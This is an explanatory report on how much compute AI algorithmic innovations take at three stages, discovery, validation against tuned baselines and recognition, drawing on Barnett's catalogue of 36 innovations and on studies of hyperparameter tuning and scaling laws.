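# The compute costs of discovering, validating and gaining recognition for an AI innovation

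## What are the three costs, and why count them separately?

Developers improve machine-learning systems by using more compute for training or by finding better algorithms, meaning changes to a model's architecture or training procedure that reach the same performance with fewer calculations. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers can seldom tell whether an idea works without training a model with it. A single idea may require compute at three stages: when someone first tries it, when someone shows that it beats well-tuned alternatives, and when a large-scale result persuades others to adopt it. People who disagree about how much compute algorithmic progress needs are often counting different stages.

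An exchange from May 2025 is a good example. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research organisation Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) summarised his team's work at the University of Chicago on the main algorithmic advances in language models. He wrote that the largest of these needed "large amounts of compute to develop and validate", and concluded that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms, would be harder than it might seem. When he posted the same text on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, a commenter called the claim about compute false. The three largest advances on his list were the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), mixture-of-experts (which uses only part of the network for each piece of text) and multi-query attention (which saves memory when a model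 generates text). According to the commenter, researchers found all three using runs some ten million times smaller than the frontier training runs of the day.

Josephson and the commenter can both be right, because "develop and validate" covers two activities and the objection is mainly about one. The commenter granted that larger runs had presumably helped to verify the three ideas, and that the versions in modern systems probably rest on bigger experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, concedes most of the disputed point in its revised version. It calls an advance "compute-dependent" according to where its main benefits are validated and realised, and adds that researchers may often first identify such advances in smaller experiments. Josephson's sentence therefore looks too strong if "develop" means "first find", but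 it may well hold if "develop" means "turn into something a frontier lab would bet on". The remaining question is whether anyone needed the large runs, or whether careful extrapolation from small ones would have been enough.

### The vocabulary of a compute estimate

In a *training run*, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, over many small steps until the model predicts its training data well. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it falls as the model gives higher probability to the word that comes next. Researchers measure a run's compute in *FLOP*. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of training steps. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained for a tenth of the steps, therefore uses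 about a hundredth of the compute, which is why researchers like to try ideas on small models first.

*Hyperparameters* are the settings that researchers choose before a run starts, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A *baseline* is the existing method against which they compare a new one. Someone who tries fifty settings for the new method and one for the old will probably see an improvement even if the new idea is worthless. To make the comparison fair, researchers use a *tuned baseline*, which means they search the old method's settings as thoroughly as the new method's. This takes many extra runs, and each run needs more compute as the scale of the test increases.

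A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, amount of training data or training compute. Researchers train several models of increasing size, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained. A *proxy run* is a small run used to predict the outcome of a larger one.

Researchers compare algorithms on a single measure, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance.

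CEG = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Suppose the old method reaches a certain loss after 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new method reaches the same loss after 2 × 10²⁰. The gain is 3, but it may be different for larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts two hypothetical algorithms. Both double efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but at 10²⁵ FLOP one still doubles it and the other multiplies it by a thousand. A gain that changes with compute is *scale-dependent*. It can start below 1, in which case the new method is less efficient than the old one until compute passes a *crossover*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the measured efficiency gain of the past decade to a handful of scale-dependent improvements.

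The CEG doesn't capture every improvement. FlashAttention, a method that reorganises how a chip moves data during one of the transformer's main calculations, has a formal gain of about 1 because the model does the same mathematics in the same number of steps. But Sanderson and colleagues credit it with making training two to four times faster by the clock. The CEG also relies on loss, and a lower loss does not correspond exactly to better performance on the tasks people care about. Josephson lists this reliance among the limits of his team's estimates.

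### Where each stage ends

*Discovery cost* is the compute used up to the first result suggesting that an idea works. This stage ends when a run, perhaps on a toy model, comes out better than the researcher expected, and the researcher decides that the idea deserves more work. The team doesn't have to report that run, so published papers rarely reveal the discovery cost directly. Even the small runs that the LessWrong commenter pointed to were the papers' final experiments, and the commenter guessed that the first promising results had taken 5 to 100 times less compute.

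*Validation cost* is the compute used to show that the idea beats well-tuned alternatives at the scales that matter. The stage ends when someone has a comparison that a sceptical engineer would act on. Which scales matter depends on the engineer. A university group that wants a better model of a hundred million parameters can finish validating on a few chips, while a company about to commit months of frontier training needs to know how the idea behaves at frontier scale. The standard also changes over time. Josephson observes that leading labs now regard experiments on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips as small, although a few years earlier such experiments would have been vast. Validating an idea for a given scale doesn't necessarily require a run at that scale. A good scaling law fitted to proxy runs may satisfy the engineer while using far less compute than training the model it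 is meant to inform.

*Recognition cost* is the compute used in the runs that persuade other researchers or developers to adopt the idea. The stage ends when they adopt it. The extra compute can be zero, if the validation experiments were persuasive enough, or very large, if the field ignored a sound small-scale result until somebody built an impressive model with the idea. Delays between the stages can have causes other than a shortage of compute. Multi-query attention, for example, appeared in 2019 and spread slowly, and the LessWrong commenter's explanation is that few people at the time cared much about the cost of generating text.

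Most published work separates two stages at most. Josephson writes of finding and validating, and Sanderson and colleagues distinguish where researchers conceive an advance from where they validate it. The three-way split is an analytical tool, not a standard taxonomy. This report counts recognition separately because outsiders tend to date an innovation from the result that made it famous. If they then treat the compute behind that result as the compute needed to discover the idea, they count compute used to persuade people as part of discovery.

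The choice of closing event can greatly change the estimated compute cost of an innovation such as mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues trace its basic ideas to 1991, mention that it was already useful in the smaller models of 2017, and say its benefits are greatest in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. An honest estimate could use any of these points, and the resulting figures would be almost unrelated.

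### Spent, required, and everything that failed

Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest attempt to measure these costs from the published record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, where it gave enough detail. His totals therefore combine discovery with any validation done at the time, but exclude later papers that tested the same idea at larger scale.

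The compute researchers used to develop an innovation can differ from the compute they needed. Barnett treats his totals as a lower bound on what researchers used, since papers omit failed and preliminary experiments, but not as a lower bound on what they needed. A team with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The totals are not an upper bound on the compute needed to find an idea either, because they show roughly what it takes to repeat the work when you already know which idea to try, and the original researchers did not. The required amount is a counterfactual, so every estimate of it depends on an assumption about how efficiently researchers could have used compute.

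Because the failures are omitted, the compute behind one success is a poor guide to the compute used in the search that produced it. Suppose a lab tries a hundred ideas at 10¹⁸ FLOP each. Ten look promising, the lab validates each of the ten at 10²⁰ FLOP, and one survives. The surviving idea took about 10²⁰ FLOP, but the lab used 1.1 × 10²¹ in total, eleven times as much. Just over four fifths of that total went on validating the nine ideas that failed. These numbers are made up, but in general false positives from small trials lead to large validation runs, so a lab that is better at choosing ideas saves most of its compute at the validation stage, even though it chooses them earlier. The total also depends on where counting starts. Barnett counts only the compute used in the paper that introduced or validated an innovation, and none of the research on which the paper built.

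Total operations also differ from *hardware capacity*, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, one H100 needs eleven or twelve days to perform 10²¹ FLOP, while a hundred need under three hours for the same total. Some ideas can't be tested without many chips, however long a researcher is willing to wait. ZeRO, a technique for dividing a model's training data structures among many processors, took a negligible number of operations to develop by Barnett's estimate, but the work used hardware equal to about fifty H100s. Because ZeRO left the mathematics unchanged, there was no need to train a model to the end to show that it would be just as good, but showing that the technique worked across many chips required many chips. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue used negligible FLOP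 in this way, so counting only FLOP would make them appear to need almost no computing resources.

### When the stages run together

In real projects, these costs overlap. DeepSeek-V3 combined mixture-of-experts with several other changes, and its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with almost 31 million for a Llama model of similar quality. The run tested the combination at scale and also publicized the methods, since Josephson and his colleagues cite it as evidence of what better algorithms can do. It makes sense to count such a run under both validation and recognition, but only once in the total. Even then, the total overstates the compute cost of the ideas, because DeepSeek wanted the model anyway and would have done a large run without them.

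A run of this kind is often more persuasive than conclusive. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 11 from the comparison with Llama, but concede that the two models ran on different chips and differed in other algorithms too. There was also no tuned baseline, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the saving came from mixture-of-experts. Developers may adopt an idea based on such a result and leave the controlled comparison until later, in which case recognition comes before validation. Large runs can also reveal problems that require new discoveries. For example, a model with many experts works badly if a few of them do all the work, and the methods for spreading the load are innovations with their own discovery costs.

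Counting the three costs separately matters for forecasts of fast AI progress because automated researchers could multiply ideas and first trials much faster than anyone could multiply chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is mainly about whether extra research labour can substitute for experiment compute. Separate counts also matter for limits on compute, because a cap that rules out large validation runs may barely affect discovery. Barnett estimates that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations in his catalogue.

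## How much compute did first demonstrations use?

Barnett's catalogue gives a total in FLOP for 27 of its 36 entries. The median is 2.76 × 10²¹, which would take one H100 about a month at full speed. The smallest is 1.95 × 10¹⁸, for a memory-saving way of calculating attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another. The largest, for a training method called multi-token prediction, is 3.85 × 10²³, about 200,000 times the smallest.

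Barnett compiled the list from five models: Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier Llama and DeepSeek models they build on. He included techniques that the developers had used, even if other researchers rarely cited them. He also included other people's ideas that a developer had modified and credited as inspiration. His compute figures for the original papers include *ablations*, runs that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. For some papers, he got the figures from the researchers themselves.

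The table shows six entries from across the range. It gives hardware capacity in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100 has a capacity of about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time for one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (a rule for updating parameters) | 2017 | 1.76 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | 5 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.00 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 11 hours |
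| RMSNorm (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | 2019 | 1.37 × 10²⁰ | 149 | 38 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.22 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 7 days |
| Grouped-query attention (a relative of multi-query attention) | 2023 | 1.91 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | 22 days |
| DeepSeekMoE (a form of mixture-of-experts) | 2024 | 1.19 × 10²³ | not given | 3.8 years |

The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. DeepSeekMoE took about 3,000 times as many operations. The last row does not measure the compute needed to have the idea, or even to see that it was promising.

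### Innovations that needed chips but few operations

Nine entries have no total because Barnett judged the number of operations negligible. Most of them are methods for spreading a training run over many chips, and ZeRO is typical. In the simplest arrangement, every chip keeps a full copy of the model's parameters and the data needed to update them. With ZeRO, each chip stores only a share and the chips exchange pieces as needed, which leaves room for a larger model. A few training steps on a large cluster are enough to measure the memory saved, the speed and the effect of the extra communication between chips.

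Eight of the nine entries have a hardware figure. ZeRO's is 50,000 TFLOP/s. The lowest is 4.5 TFLOP/s, for a 2014 technique that organises work inside a graphics chip. The highest is 479,232 TFLOP/s, equivalent to nearly 500 H100s, for PTD-P, a 2021 scheme that combines several ways of splitting a model.

The compute that the ZeRO and PTD-P teams used is negligible only compared with the huge training runs that their methods make possible. The transformer's inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for their whole paper. At full speed, ZeRO's hardware would perform that many in about thirteen minutes, and PTD-P's would do so in under a minute and a half, so the teams behind these methods may well have used more.

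Published totals can also be high for innovations that leave the mathematics unchanged. Barnett marks thirteen entries as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, and five of these still have a FLOP figure, including FlashAttention and tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer of a model among several chips. Its total is 6.98 × 10²² FLOP, because the researchers used it to train language models with billions of parameters. These training runs showed that the method was practical, and a large working model probably also helped persuade other people to use it. Much of the total therefore belongs to validation or recognition, since complete training runs weren't needed to establish that the mathematics was unchanged.

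This kind of work is easy to overlook in statistics on algorithmic progress. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes a company whose chips run at the same percentage of their peak speed year after year while its models grow. From outside, the company seems to have made no algorithmic progress, but its engineers may have worked hard just to keep that percentage from falling.

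### The first try and the published total

Many of the runs in a paper's total compute presumably happened after someone already believed in the idea, so the total overstates the compute used for the first try. It also understates the compute used for the whole search, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The LessWrong commenter who disputed Josephson's claim estimated that the final runs for the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention used around 10¹⁹ FLOP each. The commenter guessed that the first promising results took 5 to 100 times less, which is 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about two minutes to half an hour on one H100 at full speed. For the transformer, that would be 1/400 to 1/20 of Barnett's total.

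The guess is plausible, since few people begin with their largest experiment, but it is the commenter's judgement, unsupported by laboratory logs or recollections from the teams. The starting figure is rough. The commenter equates 10¹⁹ FLOP with about an hour on an H100, but at 10¹⁵ operations per second it would take nearly three hours. The commenter also warns that these three advances are unrepresentative, because large single improvements are easier to notice and people probably find them earlier, with smaller models. So the factor of 5 to 100 may not apply to the other entries in the catalogue, many of which are modest refinements.

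### Two ideas with two totals each

The catalogue has fewer distinct ideas (34) than entries because fill-in-the-middle training and multi-token prediction each appear twice, once for the original research and once for DeepSeek's later work. The papers don't support simply treating the first entry as the compute used for discovery and the second as the compute used for validation.

A language model normally learns to continue a text from left to right, so it can't use what comes after a gap. But a programming assistant often has to insert code into the middle of a file. In fill-in-the-middle training, researchers cut a document into three parts at random and move the middle part to the end. The model still reads from left to right, but it sees the text on both sides before it reaches the middle part. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in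 the Middle*, tested whether learning this skill makes a model worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged documents, once on code and once on ordinary language. That took 32 runs of 100 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) each. The models with the new training predicted text from left to right just as well as the others, and they also learned to fill gaps.

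Barnett's total for the paper is 6.55 × 10²². A standard approximation breaks it down further:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

By this formula, one of the smallest runs took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one of the largest about 4.1 × 10²¹. The four largest runs account for a quarter of the total. A single comparison at the smallest size, between one model with the rearranged documents and one without, took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the total. If such a comparison had given a good result, it could have ended the discovery stage.

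A small comparison could not have completed the validation, though, because Bavarian and colleagues wanted to show that models could learn the new skill without getting worse at others, and any harm might appear only in larger models. They also tested how many documents to rearrange, where to cut them and in what order to present the parts. Some of these choices barely changed the loss but greatly changed how well the models filled gaps in working code. Most of the paper's compute therefore went to validating the idea and learning how to use it.

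The same paper's total of 6.55 × 10²² omits both its preliminary experiments and earlier research on similar methods. Bavarian and colleagues mention the preliminary experiments but don't report them. Those experiments suggested that a model learns to fill gaps without getting worse at ordinary text generation only if it keeps learning from all three parts of the document. They also note that papers from 2020 and 2022 had rearranged documents in a similar way. When they took models that had already finished pre-training and taught them to fill gaps, the models needed a lot of extra compute to become as good. A researcher who first tried the idea this way, hoping to save compute, might have concluded that it required a lot.

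DeepSeek's fill-in-the-middle entry is a different sort of number. Barnett labels it a validation and gives it 8.64 × 10²² FLOP, citing Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*. They took a partly trained DeepSeek model and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, most of them code. The smaller of their two versions has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. The formula gives:

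6 × 2.4 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10¹² = 8.64 × 10²²

This matches the catalogue figure exactly, so the entry appears to be the compute for one training run of a finished product. Fill-in-the-middle was one of many settings in that run, and the total leaves no compute for a matching run without it. DeepSeek would have needed most of this compute anyway to train its coding model.

Counting a product run's compute as validation also requires arbitrary choices, such as whether to include the model's first 4.2 trillion tokens, which would raise the figure to 1.47 × 10²³ FLOP. Five months earlier, *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had described a family of coding models trained with a similar fill-in-the-blank task. By the same formula, the largest of these took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times as much as the later run. DeepSeek had evidently adopted the idea before its supposed validation,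 but didn't use it in the 236-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

Zhu and colleagues did run a controlled comparison of their new collection of code. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens from it, using about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on the old collection. The new collection raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 30.5% to 36.0%. One such run needs about a fourteenth of the compute in the fill-in-the-middle entry and provides much better evidence about the innovation being tested.

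Multi-token prediction is a better case for comparing original research with later testing. This method trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) compared next-token models with versions that predict two or four tokens, after 200 billion and 500 billion tokens of training. The paper has the highest compute total in the catalogue, 3.85 × 10²³.

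The longer training runs were useful because a short run may show that a method helps but give a poor idea of how much. On one measure of how closely a model's text matches a reference text, the two-token version led the ordinary model by 0.51 points after 200 billion tokens, almost twice its lead of 0.28 points after 500 billion. This is only an indication, because the differences are small and the lead on other measures shrank by different amounts.

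For DeepSeek-V3's version of multi-token prediction, Barnett gives 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of the original total. This time the figure must cover smaller, separate tests rather than the product's final training run, whose 2.8 million GPU hours come to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if the chips reached only a fifth of an H100's full speed. Such tests are much closer to what validation cost means here. DeepSeek knew which idea it wanted to test and had one model design in mind, so it isn't surprising that it needed less compute than the researchers who introduced the method.

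### Why the totals have risen

Excluding entries with negligible FLOP, Barnett estimates that the compute behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Over the same period, computing performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Seven years of growth at these central rates would multiply the FLOP per innovation by about 660 and the performance per dollar by about 6. Cheaper chips can't explain that gap, so researchers must have been spending more on experiments, with the implied cost almost doubling each year.

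The exact rate is uncertain, as the interval for FLOP implies growth of between about 80 and about 5,000 times over seven years. The hardware trend is also weakened by missing data. None of the eight entries from 2024 has a hardware figure, so the data for that trend end in November 2023, and only one of the seven entries above 10²³ FLOP has a hardware figure. Barnett notes that companies may be reluctant to disclose their hardware, and the missing figures here are mostly for the largest recent projects.

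The rise has three possible explanations. Researchers may have exhausted the easy ideas, so that each new one takes more compute to find. They may be testing ideas more thoroughly, and on larger models, before publishing. Or they may use more compute because they have it. Barnett thinks that growing hardware capacity accounts for at least part of the increase, and he finds that papers with more hardware also tend to use more FLOP. This correlation fits the third explanation but doesn't prove it, because a team whose idea takes more compute to test will also try to get more chips.

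An idea's date is a poor guide to how much compute it needs. Seven of the eight entries from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, as we would expect if the ideas themselves had become much more demanding. But the eighth, a new method for sharing the work evenly among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, took 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 140 times less than multi-token prediction had taken four months before. Tensor parallelism, in contrast, already had one of the larger totals in 2019. These two counterexamples don't refute a trend toward more demanding ideas, but they show that individual ideas can depart from it widely.

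Recent demonstrations may use more compute because most come from companies building very large models. Five of the eight entries from 2024 are DeepSeek's own work, and a sixth is Meta's scaling-law study for Llama 3. A company preparing a very large model has good reason to test its methods at considerable scale, while the university groups behind AdamW and RMSNorm had no such model to prepare. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisations, and counts five DeepSeek innovations among the 17 he lists for DeepSeek-V3. His concern is that this inflates the share of Chinese innovations, but it may also make the compute trend steeper, since DeepSeek's entries are all recent and four of the five are large. Self-citation can't account for the whole rise, because an academic group's study of annealing (saving high-quality text for the end of training) also used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP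 in 2024.

More available compute and larger tests are therefore the most likely explanations for most of the increase. They are linked, because a lab that can train a larger final model also has to validate for a larger scale. Larger tests can greatly increase the total, which in the fill-in-the-middle paper was about a thousand times the compute for one small comparison. But we can't tell from the catalogue whether ideas have also become harder to find, because harder ideas would mean more failed attempts for each success, and the published totals leave out failures. For the same reason, Barnett's projection for 2028 is best read as a forecast of what published innovations will use. If the trends hold, the median innovation that needs a significant number of operations will take 10²⁴ FLOP that year, and the median hardware will equal about a thousand H100s.

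The figures also come from a narrow part of AI research. Barnett could count only the methods he could see in open models, so he has no data on the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scales. He also excluded post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reward it for solving problems. When he wrote, post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training, so he thought its innovations might take less compute to develop. He added that this could change as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the reward-based part. Josephson expects post-training research to use smaller models but many experiments. In that case, the search could use most of the compute, and adding up the runs in successful papers would miss an even larger share of it than in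 pre-training.

Barnett proposes extending his work to post-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page for his paper lists neither that extension nor a revised catalogue, and no comparable count for post-training seems to have appeared. He also suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute they use in total for each FLOP they report. Their answers would provide a ratio that anyone estimating the compute used for a discovery currently has to guess.

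## What does a fair test against the baselines cost?

Barnett's totals combine first tries with later checks, so they don't show how much compute a good check would need on its own. We can estimate that from the design of the test. Suppose a team has a new method that looked promising in one small run. A sceptical engineer will want to know whether the team used a tuned baseline, whether the result was luck, whether both methods had the same compute, whether the gain holds at other model sizes, and whether it helps with anything the engineer wants the model to do. Most of these questions require more training runs to answer.

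### What a convincing comparison needs

Good settings for one method can be bad for another. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared *optimizers*, the rules by which a training program adjusts a model's parameters, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Many optimizers have a setting called weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters toward zero. Its best value was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW, the usual choice. A researcher who ran both at 0.1 would be comparing a tuned AdamW with an untuned Lion, even though using the same value for both would look fair.

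Equal tuning means getting each method about equally close to its own best result, which doesn't always take an equal number of trials. A *configuration* is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and some methods work well with far fewer of the possible configurations than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers. At its smallest size, it tried 128 configurations of the design that was easier to tune and 511 of the other.

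A model's score depends partly on luck, because a training program usually picks the model's starting parameters, and often the order of the data, at random. The number that starts the random generator is called the *seed*. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same baseline of 1.2 billion parameters with three seeds, and its average scores on twelve benchmarks were 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%. A new method that beats a single baseline run by 0.3 points may therefore be no better than the baseline.

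The risk of a false positive grows with the number of ideas tested. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes to the transformer. If none of them helped, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pass at least one about 62% of the time. Six changes looked like improvements at first, but only two still did after a correction for the number of changes tested.

Even two survivors may be too many, because the correction treats the noise measured from three runs as if it were known exactly. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick, the stronger of the two, with three seeds and applied a stricter test, which gave a probability of 0.0053 that a useless change would do so well. Multiplying by 19, as in their main correction, gives 0.10, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Softpick's gain may well be real, but three seeds are too few to settle it. Four other apparent improvements had only one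 seed each. Testing those with three seeds would have taken eight more runs, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the approximation from the previous section, which was beyond the team's budget.

A fair test also gives both methods the same compute, since some changes help only by using more of it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that a mixture of softmaxes, a more elaborate way of calculating the final word probabilities, lowered the loss but made training almost 40% slower. A team could have used that extra time to train the ordinary model for longer.

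Rankings can change late in training, so stopping both runs early to save compute can favor the wrong method. Narang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes had a higher loss than the baseline after an eighth of the training steps (2.227 against 2.182) but a lower one by the end (1.821 against 1.838). Wen and colleagues saw similar reversals between optimizers late in training, when the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, came down. They recommend comparing only finished models.

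A result at one size can also fail at the next. The second survivor in Zhao and colleagues' test, HybridNorm, passed at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds. Different settings might have prevented this, but nobody could have known from the smaller runs that they were needed. The amount of data matters too. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, an optimizer called Muon did best with one to four times the standard amount of data for a model's size, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. So testing at "several scales" can mean testing many combinations of model size and data amount.

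The last choice is what to measure. Loss gives a precise reading from any model, but it can mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which removes the step that makes a transformer's attention weights add up to one. The modified model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

Lourie and colleagues take a more favourable view of loss. They rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, and their own models fit that pattern. The two findings may be compatible, because Lourie and colleagues varied features such as the number of layers and the position of the normalization but kept the usual attention calculation, while Zhao and colleagues found the mismatch mainly in changes to attention's output. For most comparisons, loss is probably good enough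 to choose the finalists. Running a few benchmarks on the finalists takes little compute compared with training them, so there is little reason to skip it.

### The price of a comparison

The requirements multiply one another:

cost = methods × configurations × seeds × scales × FLOP per run

If the scales differ, the last term is an average, and in practice it is easier to calculate the compute for each scale separately and add up the results. Two methods with ten configurations each, three seeds and three scales already take 180 runs.

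The compute for one run comes from the approximation used earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens. Assume 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount of data. For a model with N parameters:

FLOP per run ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Doubling the number of parameters therefore quadruples the compute. A run with 34 million parameters takes 120 × (3.4 × 10⁷)², or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Trying 256 configurations at that size takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10¹⁹ that Barnett gives for the whole transformer paper. One run with 7 billion parameters takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as about 42,000 of the small runs.

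| Test | Total FLOP | Time for one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 34 million parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 minutes |
| 256 configurations of one method, 34 million parameters | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours |
| 256 configurations of two methods at each of four sizes, about 4 to 34 million parameters | 9.4 × 10¹⁹ | 26 hours |
| One run, 7 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 68 days |
| Three seeds of two methods, 7 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10²² | 1.1 years |
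| 256 configurations of two methods, 7 billion parameters | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 95 years |

A university group could afford the first three rows. The cost in the last row is in the same range as that of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. No sensible team would spend that much, so teams that test methods at 7 billion parameters have to find the settings some other way.

The formula also overstates the compute needed for repeated seeds, because a team can search with one seed and repeat only the best configurations. Narang and colleagues saved more compute by running each variant five times for an eighth of the full training length. Those short runs added about 63% to the compute for one full run, whereas four more full runs would have added 400%. However, the spread between runs early in training may differ from the spread at the end.

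However, the formula leaves out combinations. A lab usually wants to adopt several changes together, and testing them separately doesn't show their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and found that the gains multiplied to 21.7, but when they trained a model with all the improvements, the gain was only 7.9. Ten optional changes make 1,024 possible models, so labs have to choose a few combinations to test.

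### How many configurations are enough?

The number of configurations is the hardest term in the formula to set in advance, and Lourie and colleagues have the most direct evidence on it. They trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing random values for seven hyperparameters in each run, including the learning rate, the weight decay and the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates to its weights). They fitted scaling laws to the best losses of models with up to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on the larger models.

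They then compared fits based on smaller and larger searches. With 4 configurations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was easy to see but predicted the larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. How they counted parameters, for example, made little difference. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training made the predictions far more accurate, but they could recognise the law without it.

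Small searches fail because a scaling law describes the best loss at each model size. If a search gets close to the best loss at one size but misses badly at the next, the miss looks like an effect of size. The problem is worse for small models because fewer of their configurations are good. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (the average loss per character of text) of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

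These percentages determine how many random tries a search needs. At 4 million parameters, 16 tries have about a 73% chance of including at least one configuration that close to the best. At 134 million, four tries have the same chance. But each run at 134 million takes about a thousand times as much compute as one at 4 million, so the four runs together still take about 250 times as much compute as the sixteen.

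A margin of 0.1 bits per character may also be too wide for telling two similar methods apart. How quickly a search closes in on the best loss depends on what Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent ways in which changing the settings makes a real difference. Leaving random noise aside, their analysis gives:

expected gap to the best loss ∝ (number of tries)^(−2/γ)

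Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the gap takes four times as many tries if γ is four, but only about 1.4 times as many if γ is one, as they estimate for their larger models.

Their own experiments show that a wide search can take little compute at small sizes. The runs used 32 tokens per parameter, so each took more compute than in the table above. By the same approximation, the main runs of their largest experiment used about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, less than a third of the compute for a single run with 7 billion parameters. More than nine tenths of the runs were at the four smallest sizes but used only about 15% of the compute. The 64 runs at 268 million parameters used about half.

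### What weak baselines have done

Researchers were finding badly tuned baselines before the transformer became the dominant design. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) re-examined the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one step at a time and keeps a running memory. Two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, seemed to have beaten it. NAS came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues used a program to tune all three designs, with about 1,500 trials in the one search whose length they report.

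Melis and colleagues measured *perplexity*, a form of loss. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. On a standard collection of news text, the published results were 64.0 for NAS, 65.4 for the highway network and 69.0 for the best comparable LSTM in their table. After tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM, the old design, moved from last to first with 58.3, ahead of NAS at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2. They retrained their best models with new seeds and judged that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be luck.

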